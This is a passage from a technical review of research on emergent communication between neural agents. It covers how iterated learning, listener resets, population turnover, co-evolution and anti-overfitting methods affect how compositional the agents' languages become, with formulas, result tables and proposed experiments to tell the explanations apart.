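$K(Z)$ is the length of the shortest description of the objects, and $K(Z \mid W)$ is the length of the shortest description for someone who already has the messages. The second description includes the rule for decoding the messages and any corrections where the rule fails. A language scores high if the messages save many bits and the rule is short.

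With 64 objects, $K(Z)$ is 64 × 6 = 384 bits. Ignoring the small, fixed number of bits needed to state the general form of the rule, a compositional language leaves about 32 bits to specify, so it scores 384/32 = 12. A language that names only the colours needs about 15 bits for its rule and another 3 bits per object for the missing shape, so it scores 384/207, or about 1.9. A constant language leaves all 384 bits to specify and scores 1. The definition penalises ambiguity, which ρ does not do reliably.

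Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Elmoznino and colleagues estimate $K(Z \mid W)$ with prequential coding. A network receives the first message and assigns a probability to each possible object. Encoding the correct object takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gave it. The network then trains on this pair and repeats the process with the next one. The total number of bits is the length of a code for the whole list of objects, because a receiver with an identical network could repeat the same training and decode each object in turn.

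An ideal learner that knows the language is compositional would need 3 bits for the first colour symbol, log₂ 7 bits for the next new one, and none for symbols it has already seen. For colour and shape together, this adds up to about 31 bits. Specifying which position carries the colour takes one more bit, bringing the total to 32, the same as before. Real networks need more because they also have to discover that the language is compositional.

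Prequential coding is a test of learning speed. The code length is the area under a curve of prediction errors, so the higher score for languages from iterated learning means that new networks learn to decode them faster. This supports the account on the listener's side. It is weaker independent evidence that the languages are compositional, because any language the network learns quickly gets a high score.

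Ren's area under the learning curve is a related quantity, but it equals a code length only if the network sees each example once, as the AI researcher Jack Rae points out in a talk that the thesis discusses. Ren and Sutherland's networks trained on the same four examples repeatedly, so their figures show which languages are easier to learn but not how many bits each takes to encode.

### Learning speed and the Bayesian prior

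Griffiths and Kalish showed that chains of Bayesian learners that sample their language converge to the learners' prior. Neural networks have no explicit prior, but prequential coding suggests a way to infer one. Suppose a Bayesian learner sees each object once, with the correct message from a language $L$. The rules of probability give

$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log_2 P(m_n \mid x_n, \text{earlier pairs}) = -\log_2 P(L).$$

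The left side is the learner's total prediction loss. Only one language fits all the pairs, so the product of the predictions is the learner's prior probability for that language. For such a learner, a language with a high prior is by definition one it learns quickly.

One can calculate the same sum for a network and treat it as the network's implied prior, but only approximately. Unlike a Bayesian learner's total, a network's total depends on the order in which it sees the objects, as well as on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A network whose training is stopped early also does not choose its language by either of the rules that Griffiths and Kalish analysed.

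The comparison still shows how strong the preference would have to be. With 64 objects, there are about 4 × 10⁷⁹ times as many one-to-one languages as compositional ones. In a chain of samplers, compositional languages would be as common as all the others together only if each compositional language had a prior about 4 × 10⁷⁹ times higher than the average irregular language. That is a difference of 264 bits, or about 4 bits per object. In the four-object world, a prior twice as high would be enough.

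A learner that behaved like a sampler and only slightly preferred compositional languages would therefore still speak irregular ones nearly all the time. Since neural iterated learning reached a ρ above 0.9, either the networks' implied preference is very strong or the procedure amplifies a weaker one, as chains of maximizers can. One could use Ren and Sutherland's timings for a test in the small world, by running a long chain without the game and checking whether the languages that networks learn fastest also appear most often.

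The amount of data also affects which rules networks learn. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) describes learning as a trade-off between keeping the description of a rule short and keeping the description of its errors short. With more data, a more complex rule can shorten the description of the errors by more than it lengthens the description of the rule. In the experiments, the features that networks relied on changed with the amount of data in the same way as those of an ideal compressor.

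Under this theory, recording one exception in an otherwise regular language for 64 objects takes about 12 bits, 6 for the object and 6 for its message. Leaving it out adds at least 6 bits for the correct message each time the object comes up, so the exception is generally worth recording only if the object comes up more than twice. Similarly, in De Ponte and colleagues' simulations, the signals for the most common meanings were slowest to change. In neural iterated learning, training the speaker briefly may have a similar effect to giving it little data, although the theory concerns the number of examples, not the number of updates.

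### Constant languages are easier still

Some languages have shorter descriptions than compositional ones. With 64 possible messages, a language that uses the same message for every object takes only 6 bits to specify, while a compositional one takes about 32. Networks learned these single-message languages fastest in Ren and Sutherland's experiment.

*Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) describes a more general tendency behind this. Early in training, networks give the best answer possible without using the input, based only on how common each answer is. The paper proves this for linear networks with bias terms (parameters that add a fixed amount to the output regardless of the input) and also examines larger networks and human learners.

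If every letter is equally common in each position, a speaker at this early stage guesses at random. But if the teacher uses one message for many objects, a speaker that stops at this stage is likely to use that message for other objects too. If it always sent its most probable message, it would give every object the same name.

Ren argues that accuracy on the training data rules out ambiguous languages before compositional and holistic languages start to compete. That is true if the training labels distinguish all the objects. In neural iterated learning, however, the labels are the previous speaker's messages. If that speaker's language is ambiguous, a new speaker can still reproduce it perfectly, and only the referential game penalises giving different objects the same name.

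## Replacing only the listener, or some members of a population

Neural iterated learning passes on a language as a list of object-message pairs. Researchers also use the term "iterated learning" for procedures that store no pairs. The simplest is listener reset, which regularly replaces the listener with an untrained one while the speaker keeps its parameters. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* uses this method with three listeners that play with the same speakers, and resets all three listeners after every 40 passes through the data.

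Neural iterated learning makes a language more structured because irregular names disappear when the new speaker doesn't have time to learn them. After a listener reset, the speaker still knows all its names, so it will drop an irregular one only if the rewards favor doing so.

The almost regular language (ρ = 0.93) in Ren and colleagues' experiment shows how this could happen. It names the yellow star "dh" and the red capsule "hc", the reverse of what the rule predicts. A listener that has played for a long time has learned this swap. When the speaker uses the regular name "hc" for the yellow star, this listener will probably choose the red capsule if it is among the candidates, and the speaker gets no reward. A new listener tends to learn the general rule first, so for a while it identifies the yellow star more reliably from "hc" than from "dh", and the speaker earns more reward for the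 regular name. This advantage disappears once the listener has learned the exceptions too, and returns after the next reset.

The speaker also has to try "hc" occasionally, because REINFORCE can only strengthen messages that the speaker sends. A speaker that has settled on one name for each object may never find the better one, no matter how many times the listener is replaced. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, resetting only the listener raised ρ but left accuracy on withheld objects close to chance.

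### Fifty listeners for one speaker

*Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication* (Li and Bowling, 2019) is the main study of listener reset. Its 32 objects combine eight colours with four shapes. The speaker sends two symbols from a vocabulary of eight, and the listener chooses among five objects. Both agents are LSTMs that learn by REINFORCE.

They first checked whether new listeners learn a compositional language faster than an irregular one. They made one perfectly compositional language and 100 others by shuffling its messages among the objects, and taught each language to 30 untrained listeners. The listeners learned the compositional language much faster. The shuffled languages had an average ρ of 0.13, so the shuffle was probably partial, as in Ren and colleagues' test. A partial shuffle should, if anything, narrow the gap in learning speed.

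In the main experiment, a new listener replaced the old one every 6,000 training steps, so the same speaker played with 50 listeners over 300,000 steps. In the control condition, the speaker kept the same listener for all 300,000 steps. Li and Bowling ran each condition 1,000 times, so chance differences between runs hardly affect the averages.

Both conditions ended with a success rate of about 97%, but ρ rose to 0.59 with resets and fell to 0.51 without them. To measure how easy a language was to teach, Li and Bowling froze the speaker and trained 30 new listeners on its messages for 1,000 steps. The languages became easier to teach as resets continued. Without resets, they became harder to teach, although the speaker and its one listener still communicated successfully.

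The difference is clearer in the best languages than in the averages. In one above-average run with resets, ρ reached 0.97. The first letter gave the colour and the second the shape for every object except the yellow circle, which was "ga" instead of "gc". The most structured language from the 1,000 runs without resets had a ρ of 0.83. Its second letter gave the colour of every object except one triangle, because the green and pink triangles were both "gh". Its first letter gave the shape, but squares had two possible first letters and stars had three, so a new listener had to learn seven first letters instead of four.

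Still, languages averaging 0.59 are far from compositional. Neural iterated learning reached values above 0.9 in a world twice as large, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different settings. Li and Bowling also saw the same trends using 512 objects with three attributes, 15,000 steps per listener and 100 runs per condition.

### Why ten listeners help less than one

Li and Bowling expected a population of listeners to work even better, because replacing the only listener is an abrupt change for the speaker, and a mixture of old and new listeners might apply the same pressure more smoothly. The speaker sent each message to all of its 2 or 10 listeners and received their average score as its reward. Each listener still lasted 6,000 steps, but the resets were staggered, so a new listener arrived every 3,000 steps in the population of 2 and every 600 steps in the population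 of 10. In another version, they replaced all the listeners at once.

| Listeners | ρ, no resets | ρ, staggered resets | ρ, all reset at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | same as all at once | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 10 | rose slightly | about 0.56 | 0.59 |

Staggered resets helped less as the population grew, while resetting everyone at once gave 0.59 for every population size. The results for ease of teaching were similar, except that with two listeners, new listeners learned the languages from simultaneous resets slightly faster at first, but did better with those from staggered resets after about 200 steps.

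Li and Bowling propose an explanation based on the entropy of the speaker's policy. When a new listener arrives, success drops, so the speaker has more to gain from the entropy bonus and starts to vary its messages. The variations that are easier for the new listener to learn survive.

The formula for the speaker's update supports this. Suppose that an untrained listener picks one of the five objects at random. The speaker then wins a fifth of the rounds whichever message it sends, and the part of the update that comes from the reward averages out to zero:

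$$\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla \log p_A(m \mid x)\big] = 0.2\sum_m p_A(m \mid x)\,\nabla \log p_A(m \mid x) = 0.2\,\nabla \sum_m p_A(m \mid x) = 0.$$

The last sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. For a short time after the reset, only the entropy bonus changes the speaker, moving it away from its old messages. With ten listeners reset one at a time, the other nine still reward the old messages, so about nine-tenths of the pull towards them remains. With two listeners, about half remains. If all the listeners are new, none remains, however many there are.

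The training curves fit this account. After each reset, success fell to 20% with one listener, to about 55% with two listeners and staggered resets, and only to about 82% with ten. The speaker's entropy jumped at each reset with one or two listeners, but with ten it jumped visibly only when all ten were replaced at once.

Li and Bowling did not control the entropy directly, so the jumps might accompany the improvement without causing it. The strongest evidence for a causal role comes from their preliminary tests. When the speaker's entropy bonus had a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.1, resets had no clear effect on how easily new listeners learned the language. This fits the explanation, but it also means the benefit depends on a setting they chose partly because it made the benefit visible.

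The explanation also seems to conflict with Ren and colleagues' finding that ρ falls when a new speaker plays with an untrained listener, but both may be right. Ren and colleagues' speaker had just learned a fairly regular language, which random rewards could easily spoil. Li and Bowling's speaker had an entrenched language with a ρ just over 0.5, so disrupting it did less harm and sometimes led to a better language.

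Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, dispute that ease of teaching is what matters. They argue that resetting only the listener makes the wrong agent forget, since the speaker produces the language. In the same world of 32 objects, they periodically reset 90% of the weights in each agent, which led to a clearly higher ρ than resetting the whole listener. This doesn't entirely remove the pressure for a language that is easy to teach, though, because a listener with 90% of its weights reset still has a lot to learn from the speaker.

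### New members in both roles

Li and Bowling kept the same speaker throughout each of their experiments. Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, replaced agents in both roles. They used Kottur and colleagues' two-way game between a questioner and an answerer, with a population of five questioners and five answerers. In each pass through the training data, one randomly chosen questioner played with one randomly chosen answerer, and both learned from the rewards.

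Every 25,000 passes, the program replaced one questioner and one answerer with untrained agents. Cogswell and colleagues compared three rules for choosing them:

- pick both at random
- pick the two with the lowest accuracy on validation data, but choose at random one time in five
- pick the two oldest

Each run had seven replacements. Under the third rule, all the original agents were gone after five replacements. Under the first rule, each original agent had about a 21% chance of lasting to the end.

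As in listener reset, new agents learn only by playing the game. A new answerer plays with five questioners, four of which already know the language, and it gets rewards sooner if it uses symbols they understand. Cogswell and colleagues call this implicit transmission, in contrast to the explicit teaching step in iterated learning. Unlike in listener reset, the agents that do most of the describing are eventually replaced too, so the language has to pass from one speaker to another to survive.

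Cogswell and colleagues also made the test harder by withholding whole pairs of values, for example every object that was both green and dotted. Kottur and colleagues had withheld individual objects at random, so an agent with one symbol for "red triangle" and another for "red and filled" could describe a filled red triangle it had never seen without having a word for red. Guessing both attributes at random is right one time in sixteen, or about 6%. Cogswell and colleagues ran each condition 16 times, with four random seeds and four ways of dividing the data.

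Accuracy on the withheld combinations rose from 13% to 46% in the best configuration. All three replacement rules beat training without replacement, and none was consistently better than the others. Removing the worst agents apparently makes little difference, so the improvement probably doesn't come from selection among agents. Populations without replacement usually did somewhat better than single pairs, but the difference was often not significant.

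Kottur and colleagues left open whether the smaller vocabulary or the loss of memory had made their agents generalise better. Cogswell and colleagues tested large and small vocabularies, each with and without memory. Removing the memory made no difference for single pairs and only a small one for populations, where it helped with small vocabularies and hurt with large ones. The smaller vocabulary was therefore probably the main cause.

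These gains are surprising because only one agent in five was new in each role, and Li and Bowling found that gradual replacement does little. A likely reason is that new speakers joined as well as new listeners. A speaker that has to learn the language from the rewards of several partners may never acquire some of its irregularities, much as a new speaker in neural iterated learning fails to learn them in time. But neither study tested this explanation, and the two differ in the game and in the measure of success.

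Cogswell and colleagues also checked whether new agents really learn the language of the older ones. If they did, answerers in the same population should use the same symbols for the same objects, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. For two answerers $i$ and $j$, the researchers compared the probabilities that each gives to the possible symbols $m$ in the same situation:

$$D_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_m p_i(m)\,\log\frac{p_i(m)}{p_j(m)}\right].$$

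The average runs over objects, questioners and rounds of the dialogue. $D_{ij}$ is zero if the two answerers always give the same probabilities, and grows as their probabilities diverge. Untrained agents also have a low $D_{ij}$, because they all use every symbol about equally often. The measure is therefore informative only for agents that play well.

Answerers from the same population were far more alike than answerers from independently trained pairs. Replacement made them even more alike, by an amount that depended on the vocabulary. For example, a new answerer that had trained for about 3,000 passes used almost the same language as one that had trained for 13,000, and the questioner made the same mistakes with both on green circles, purple circles and red triangles. An answerer that trained for a similar time with a single untrained partner had a much less regular language.

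This is good evidence that newcomers adopt the existing language, but it doesn't prove that passing the language on made it more compositional. Each replacement also disrupts the remaining agents, and by Li and Bowling's account, that disruption alone could increase compositionality.

### Changing the networks along with the language

The experiments so far keep the design of the networks, and therefore their inductive bias, fixed. *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games* (Dagan, Hupkes and Bruni, 2020) lets the design change as well. The objects were small pictures of a circle, square or triangle in one of three colours, two sizes and nine positions, giving 162 different descriptions. The speaker could send up to five symbols from a vocabulary of four, and the listener chose among four pictures.

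Dagan and colleagues trained 16 speakers and 16 listeners, pairing one of each at random at every step. Every 5,000 steps, they removed four agents from each group. In the first set of runs, they replaced these with untrained LSTMs and chose which agents to remove at random, by age or by performance. They measured performance as an agent's average error from its creation up to the age of the youngest agent. This measure therefore favored agents that learned fast, and older agents gained no advantage from their longer training.

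In the other runs, the program replaced the worst agents with variants of the best one. Each variant had the best agent's recurrent network design with one random change, such as a new connection, a different activation function or an additional node. The variants still had to learn the language by playing with the older agents. Dagan and colleagues call this co-evolution, because the language adapts to the networks while the networks adapt to the task and the language.

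All the populations reached an accuracy of around 95%, but co-evolution did better on the measures of language and learning. Its languages had a higher ρ, its speakers agreed more with each other, and the number of different messages they used was closer to 162. New agents also learned faster. Most of the change was in the listeners, whose networks became much more complex, while the best speaker kept its simple initial design.

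To separate the effects, Dagan and colleagues froze a trained speaker and let a new listener learn from it. New listeners learned faster and reached higher accuracy when the speaker came from a population that replaced its worst performers than when it came from a single pair. Replacing the oldest agents or random ones had no such benefit. Cogswell and colleagues, by contrast, found that the choice of which agents to replace makes no difference. The results may differ because Dagan and colleagues' rule selects for fast learning, which their test also measures. They ran each test 10 times but always with the same frozen speaker, so their results may depend on the choice of speaker.

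Results were best when an evolved speaker taught an evolved listener. Better networks explain some of the gain, because evolved networks also beat LSTMs when both agents started from scratch. They don't explain all of it, because an evolved listener learned much less well from a speaker that had an evolved design but had trained in a single pair.

Griffiths and Kalish's chains consist of Bayesian learners who all share one prior. The equivalent of co-evolution in these chains would be a prior that changes between generations. If the prior can shift towards whatever language is in use, the final language depends on the chain's history as well as on the initial prior.

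### Agents that both speak and listen

People can speak the words they learn by listening, but the agents in the studies above can't, because a listener never speaks. The agents in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila et al., 2026) speak and listen with the same parameters. In each round, two random members of the population see the same scene, for example ten photographs of faces. One sends a single symbol from a vocabulary of 100, and the other has to pick the face it refers to.

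The speaker learns by REINFORCE and does not update after a failure. The listener learns which object the symbol referred to, which the program reveals if the guess was wrong. It also learns to send the same symbol when it has to refer to that object itself, using the cross-entropy loss that trains the new speaker in neural iterated learning. The listener therefore learns from its partner's object-message pairs, but one at a time during the game, without a stored list.

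Toquebiau and colleagues measured how far the agents agreed on their words. For a given scene, if $u_w$ of the $N$ agents use the symbol $w$, the probability that two random agents use the same symbol is

$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_w u_w(u_w - 1).$$

If eight of ten agents use one symbol and two use another, the share of ordered pairs of agents that use the same symbol is (56 + 2)/90, or 64%. Toquebiau and colleagues call the average of this share over many scenes the conventionality of the language. They compared their agents with a population of the same size in which half the agents only spoke and the other half only listened. The table gives the results for ten agents after two million rounds.

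| Scene | Success, both roles | Agreement, both roles | Success, fixed roles | Agreement, fixed roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 colours | 99.1% | 93.2% | 97.4% | 5.8% |
| 2 everyday objects | 99.6% | 94.1% | 97.9% | 1.6% |
| 10 faces | 97.4% | 82.7% | 88.5% | 13.8% |
| 10 everyday scenes | 96.5% | 81.9% | 82.6% | 10.1% |

When agents are always speakers or always listeners, they can play well without sharing a language, because each speaker has its own and the listeners learn all of them. Teaching the listeners to imitate the speakers barely helped, raising agreement on the faces from 13.8% to 18.9%, since the listeners never used what they had learned.

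This result seems to differ from that of Cogswell and colleagues, whose answerers had fixed roles and grew more alike. Vocabulary size may explain part of the difference. In Toquebiau and colleagues' experiments, fixed-role speakers agreed 81% of the time when they had 10 symbols, which are too few to play this game well, but only 6% of the time when they had 500. Cogswell and colleagues gave their agents at most 64 symbols and measured only how much more alike the answerers were than independent ones.

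To test how easy the languages were to learn, the researchers trained populations of 100 agents on the colour scenes, without replacing any, until they reached 95% success, then added one new agent as a listener. They varied how strongly the original agents imitated each other and ran 30 populations for each strength. Stronger imitation increased agreement and cut the time the newcomer needed to reach 95% success, from about 10,000 rounds without imitation to fewer than 5,000 with the strongest.

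These languages could be easier to learn because the newcomer hears the same symbol for the same colour from everyone, because there are fewer symbols to learn, or both. In the populations of ten, nine symbols accounted for 95% of what agents said about colours with imitation, compared with about 20 without it. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Success also falls slightly as imitation increases agreement.

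The study measures conventions, not compositionality. Its one-symbol messages have no parts that could stand for separate attributes, and Toquebiau and colleagues name longer messages as the natural next step. The symbols that emerged don't look like building blocks for a compositional language either. One tended to go with smiling, young and blond people, and another with older men with gray hair. These languages were easier to learn because agents agreed on them, whereas Li and Bowling's were easier to learn because their parts had more regular meanings, and a population could have either property without the other.

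The table sets these procedures next to neural iterated learning. The last column lists different measures, so it can't serve as a ranking.

| Study | What the program replaces | How newcomers get the language | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Speaker and listener in every generation | The speaker trains on stored pairs, the listener on the new speaker's messages | ρ and accuracy on withheld objects |
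| Li and Bowling | The listener, every 6,000 steps | Play with the same speaker | ρ (0.59 instead of 0.51) and ease of teaching |
| Zhou and colleagues | 90% of the weights in both agents | The remaining weights, and play | ρ, compared with resetting the listener |
| Cogswell and colleagues | One of five questioners and one of five answerers | Play with older agents | Accuracy on withheld combinations (46% instead of 13%) |
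| Dagan and colleagues | Four of 16 speakers and four of 16 listeners, in some runs with altered designs | Play with older agents | Ease of learning, and with altered designs also ρ and agreement |
| Toquebiau and colleagues | Nothing | Play and imitation | Agreement on words and ease of learning |

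## Other explanations of why resets help

The usual explanation, as Ren restates it, is that networks learn simple mappings faster and iterated learning amplifies this preference. But a reset also undoes the adjustments that two partners have made to each other and erases part of what a network has memorised. Either effect might make a language more compositional without any preference building up over generations. Some researchers also get structured languages without resets.

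### Overfitting to a partner

A network overfits when it fits its training examples in a way that fails on new ones. In *Emergent Communication*, Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022) asked which part of the referential game overfits. In their version, the listener reconstructs the object $x$ from the message $m$. Both agents are trained to minimise the average of $-\log p_B(x \mid m)$, where $p_B(x \mid m)$ is the probability the listener gives to the right object.

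Every speaker has an ideal listener, which knows exactly how likely each object is after each message. Bayes' rule gives its probabilities, $p^*(x \mid m)$, from the speaker's own. Adding and subtracting $\log p^*(x \mid m)$ splits the loss in two:

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_B(x \mid m)\big] = \underbrace{H(X \mid M)}_{\text{information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m\, D_{KL}\big(p^*(\cdot \mid m)\,\|\,p_B(\cdot \mid m)\big)}_{\text{co-adaptation}}$$

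The information part of the loss measures ambiguity, the uncertainty about the object that remains even for the ideal listener. The co-adaptation part measures how far the actual listener is from the ideal one. In the four-object world, a colour-only language leaves one bit of uncertainty. If the listener gives 40% to each of the two objects of the right colour and 10% to each of the others, the total loss is −log₂ 0.4 ≈ 1.32 bits, of which 1 is information and 0.32 is co-adaptation.

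The listener can reduce only the co-adaptation part, while the speaker can reduce both. The information part is zero for every unambiguous language, whether compositional or holistic, so any pressure towards structure must come from the co-adaptation part. That part pushes the speaker towards messages that its current, imperfect listener can decode, and it falls to zero once the listener is ideal.

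Rita and colleagues measured the two parts in a world of a million objects (six attributes with ten values each), of which the agents trained on 4,000. To estimate the information part, they froze the speaker and trained an extra listener until it stopped improving. The information part soon fell to almost zero on both training and unseen objects, so the speaker's messages distinguished unseen objects too. The co-adaptation part kept falling on the training objects but grew on unseen ones, because the listener was overfitting to the messages it had trained on.

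The speaker still needs the co-adaptation pressure. When Rita and colleagues removed it from the speaker's objective, held-out accuracy was 15 points lower. They therefore kept the pressure but prevented the listener from overfitting. After every speaker update, they replaced the listener with an untrained one and trained it either for a fixed number of steps or until it stopped improving on a separate validation set. With fewer than 50 steps, the agents played badly. Between 50 and 250 steps, they did well on both training objects and new ones. Beyond 250, accuracy stayed perfect on the training objects but fell sharply on new ones.

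They also tried ordinary regularisation, which discourages the listener from memorising without replacing it. Dropout switches off random units during training, and weight decay pulls the weights towards zero. Removing layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside the network, also helped. Held-out accuracy in the table is the average share of attributes that a newly trained listener gets right, so it doesn't depend on how badly the old listener had overfitted.

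| Listener | Held-out accuracy | ρ | Co-adaptation loss on unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained continuously | 0.58 | 0.22 | 4.64 |
| Dropout | 0.64 | 0.24 | 4.86 |
| No layer normalisation | 0.70 | 0.24 | 4.68 |
| Weight decay | 0.72 | 0.25 | 4.29 |
| Weight decay, no layer normalisation | 0.87 | 0.30 | 2.12 |
| New after each speaker update, early stopping | 0.95 | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| New after each speaker update, best fixed number of steps | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.97 |

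The gain in held-out accuracy is larger when measured by whole objects than by single attributes. If errors on the six attributes were independent, a listener that gets 58% of attributes right would reconstruct about 4% of objects completely, and one that gets 95% right would reconstruct about 74%.

The speaker in this experiment is never replaced and no stored pairs pass between generations, but the last two rows still rely on resets. They use Li and Bowling's listener reset, with a new listener for every update instead of every 6,000 steps. The row that combines weight decay with no layer normalisation is the fairer test of whether resets are necessary. That setup achieved 0.29 of the 0.37 gain in held-out accuracy but less than half of the gain in ρ. Either resets do something more for structure, or this regularisation was too weak. Regularising the speaker instead made almost no difference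 (0.62 and 0.22).

On photographs, controlling the listener's overfitting improved generalisation but not ρ. With 2,123 pictures of faces to train on and 1,000 candidates per round, accuracy on new pictures rose from 0.39 to 0.69, while ρ went from 0.32 to 0.30. Rita and colleagues conclude that ρ doesn't capture the structure of languages about images. Alternatively, reducing the listener's overfitting may not always lead to a compositional language.

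In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, by contrast, resets made compositional languages more common but did not raise average accuracy on held-out combinations. Agents without resets scored 93.6% in training and 77.7% on held-out combinations, which the paper describes as heavy overfitting. Of the 80 runs with resets, the 43 compositional ones scored 79.3% on held-out combinations and the other 37 scored 75.9%. The average across all 80 runs was 77.7%, the same as without resets.

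### Does overfitting replace the inductive bias?

Rita and colleagues define overfitting as the gap between the loss on the training objects and the loss on all objects. If the agents train on every object, there is no gap. Yet resets raised ρ from about 0.3 to above 0.9 in Ren and colleagues' main experiment, which used all 64 objects, so overfitting in this sense can't be the whole explanation.

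This explanation also needs an inductive bias, because a half-trained listener pushes the speaker towards structure only if it learns general patterns before exceptions. Rita and colleagues say that inductive biases did not produce their compositional languages, but their experiments never removed the listener's own bias. Their results do challenge the need for generations of speakers, since compositional languages emerged with only one speaker.

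The mathematical model of repeated learning in Ren and colleagues' 2023 study suggests that a single well-regularised learner cannot match the effect of many generations. In the four-object example, a single learner can favour dependence on colour over the exclusive-or by a factor of at most 2, however strong the regularisation, compared with about 18 after ten generations.

*Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context* (2026) also assumes that conventions can overfit to one partner, and has a speaker communicate with several listeners. In Li and Bowling's experiments, however, adding listeners without resetting any of them raised ρ only slightly. Apparently, several listeners that have all trained with the speaker for a long time can adapt to its irregular names as well as one can.

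### Forgetting and relearning

Zhou and colleagues propose that iterated learning is one case of a more general process, in which a network repeatedly forgets part of what it knows and learns it again. They count a step as forgetting if it lowers accuracy on the training data but leaves some information about that data in the network. They hypothesize that relearning strengthens whatever survives the forgetting and proves useful each time. In neural iterated learning, stopping the new speaker's training early causes the forgetting, and the relearning happens during the game.

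To find out what a network forgets first, they trained a speaker to name 32 objects, half with names from a compositional language and half with names from a shuffled version of it. At each training step, they copied the speaker, damaged the copy and tested it on both halves. They chose the weights to damage either at random or by their initial size, and either set them to zero or gave them new random values. Every kind of damage erased more of the shuffled names than of the compositional ones.

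This supports the inductive-bias account, because a network with no preference would lose both halves equally. Zhou and colleagues measure the preference by how well names survive damage, whereas Ren and colleagues measure it by how quickly a network learns them.

In Zhou and colleagues' second experiment, resetting 90% of the weights in both agents worked better than resetting the whole listener. They kept the same tenth of the weights at every reset, those with the largest initial values, and the advantage remained when they ran 50 generations instead of 100. They did not compare this method with neural iterated learning, which fully resets both agents and then trains them on stored pairs, so it is unknown whether partial forgetting can match it.

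Ren and colleagues assumed that ρ rises while the new speaker learns and stays level during play. In their third experiment, Zhou and colleagues ran neural iterated learning with its best settings and tracked ρ through both phases. Learning from the stored pairs raised ρ from the level of an untrained speaker, but often no higher than the previous generation's final value. The speaker generally passed that value during play. The regular parts of the language stayed the same across generations, while the irregular parts fluctuated and shrank.

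So the networks' preference may have much of its effect during the game. The new speaker still has to learn from the old one, but it may not need to copy exactly. Elberg and colleagues' looser form of copying, which lets the new speaker change the messages, made the languages more compositional with little loss of accuracy.

Researchers in reinforcement learning also reset networks, for reasons unrelated to language. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that agents rely too much on their early experience, and that periodically resetting part of the network improves their performance on video games and simulated control tasks. *AltNet* (2025) treats this over-reliance as one form of a gradual loss of the ability to learn, whose exact cause is still unknown. Agents in referential games often train by reinforcement learning too,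 so an old speaker might keep its first irregular names because it has become worse at learning new ones.

That would explain why resets help a language change, but not why it changes towards compositionality. One could test this explanation by teaching the same new language to an old speaker and an untrained one. If the old speaker learns the language just as quickly, resets must work in some other way.

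### Structure without resets

Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026) get compositional languages by changing the game. Their method, Composition through Decomposition (CTD), has two steps. In the first, the speaker sees several objects that share one property, such as a blue circle and a blue square. It averages its internal representations of them, finds the closest vector in a codebook (a list of vectors learned during training), and sends that vector as a single word. The listener then has to use the word to find an object that fits. A word for one particular object would be little use here, because the objects share only their colour.

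In the second step, the objects share several attributes, and the speaker describes them with several words from the same codebook. The researchers tested the agents on combinations not in the training data, with 20 distractors. The table also gives their matching score, which measures how well the words match the attribute values one to one.

| World | Accuracy, second step only | Accuracy, first step only | Accuracy, both steps | Matching score, second step only → both |
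|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five attributes, one-hot | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 → 1.00 |
| Pictures of coloured shapes | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.47 → 1.00 |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.58 → 0.95 |
| Five attributes, drawn as QR codes | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.17 → 0.17 |

In the first three worlds, agents that had only learned single words could already combine them to describe new objects, and in the digit world further training made them slightly worse. The perfect language in the first world has a posdis of only 0.05 because the speaker's words come in no fixed order. Results on photographs of everyday scenes were less conclusive.

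The results with QR codes show that the method depends on how the objects are presented to the agents. QR codes carry the same kind of information as one-hot vectors, but the codes for objects that share an attribute don't look alike in any simple way. The agents identified the objects almost perfectly, but with unstructured messages. This matches the finding that networks are biased toward messages whose parts follow the input features.

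The game with several targets comes from *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021). Carmeli and colleagues report that its agents scored at most 0.66 out of 1 on a measure of how closely messages match the intended phrases, so several targets alone are probably not enough. They do seem necessary in the newer method, since the measures of compositionality fell almost to chance when the speaker saw only one target in the first step.

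CTD works partly because it gives the agents information that agents developing a language usually lack. Grouping the objects requires knowing which ones share an attribute. The codebook has exactly as many words as there are attribute values, and each message has as many words as the description needs. When Carmeli and colleagues gave the agents 20 words for the ten digits, accuracy stayed perfect, but about a third of the word uses were synonyms.

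CTD isn't an alternative to the inductive-bias account, because it shows that resets aren't necessary for a compositional language but doesn't explain why they help. Carmeli and colleagues also did not compare it with iterated learning. Other changes to the game are less reliable. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, a version without resets penalised the speaker for varied messages and made the listener guess after every symbol, and none of the runs produced a compositional language. Elberg and colleagues also made the listener guess after every symbol, but they combined this with iterated learning, and the languages became more structured.

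### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The explanations overlap, but they make different predictions about some experiments.

| Experiment | Preference amplified over generations | Overfitting to a partner | Forgetting and relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset agents that train on every object | ρ rises | No effect on ρ | ρ rises |
| Regularise one listener until it does as well on unseen objects as a reset one | Lower ρ than with resets | Same ρ | Lower ρ than with resets |
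| Give the agents the same initial weights at every reset | ρ rises about as much | ρ rises about as much | ρ rises less |
| Track when ρ overtakes the previous generation | While the speaker learns from stored pairs | While the listener is still new | During play |

Ren and colleagues' results count against overfitting (first row) as a full explanation. Zhou and colleagues' third experiment addresses the last row. It favours forgetting and relearning over Ren and colleagues' version of the argument, although a preference that acted during play would lead to the same result.

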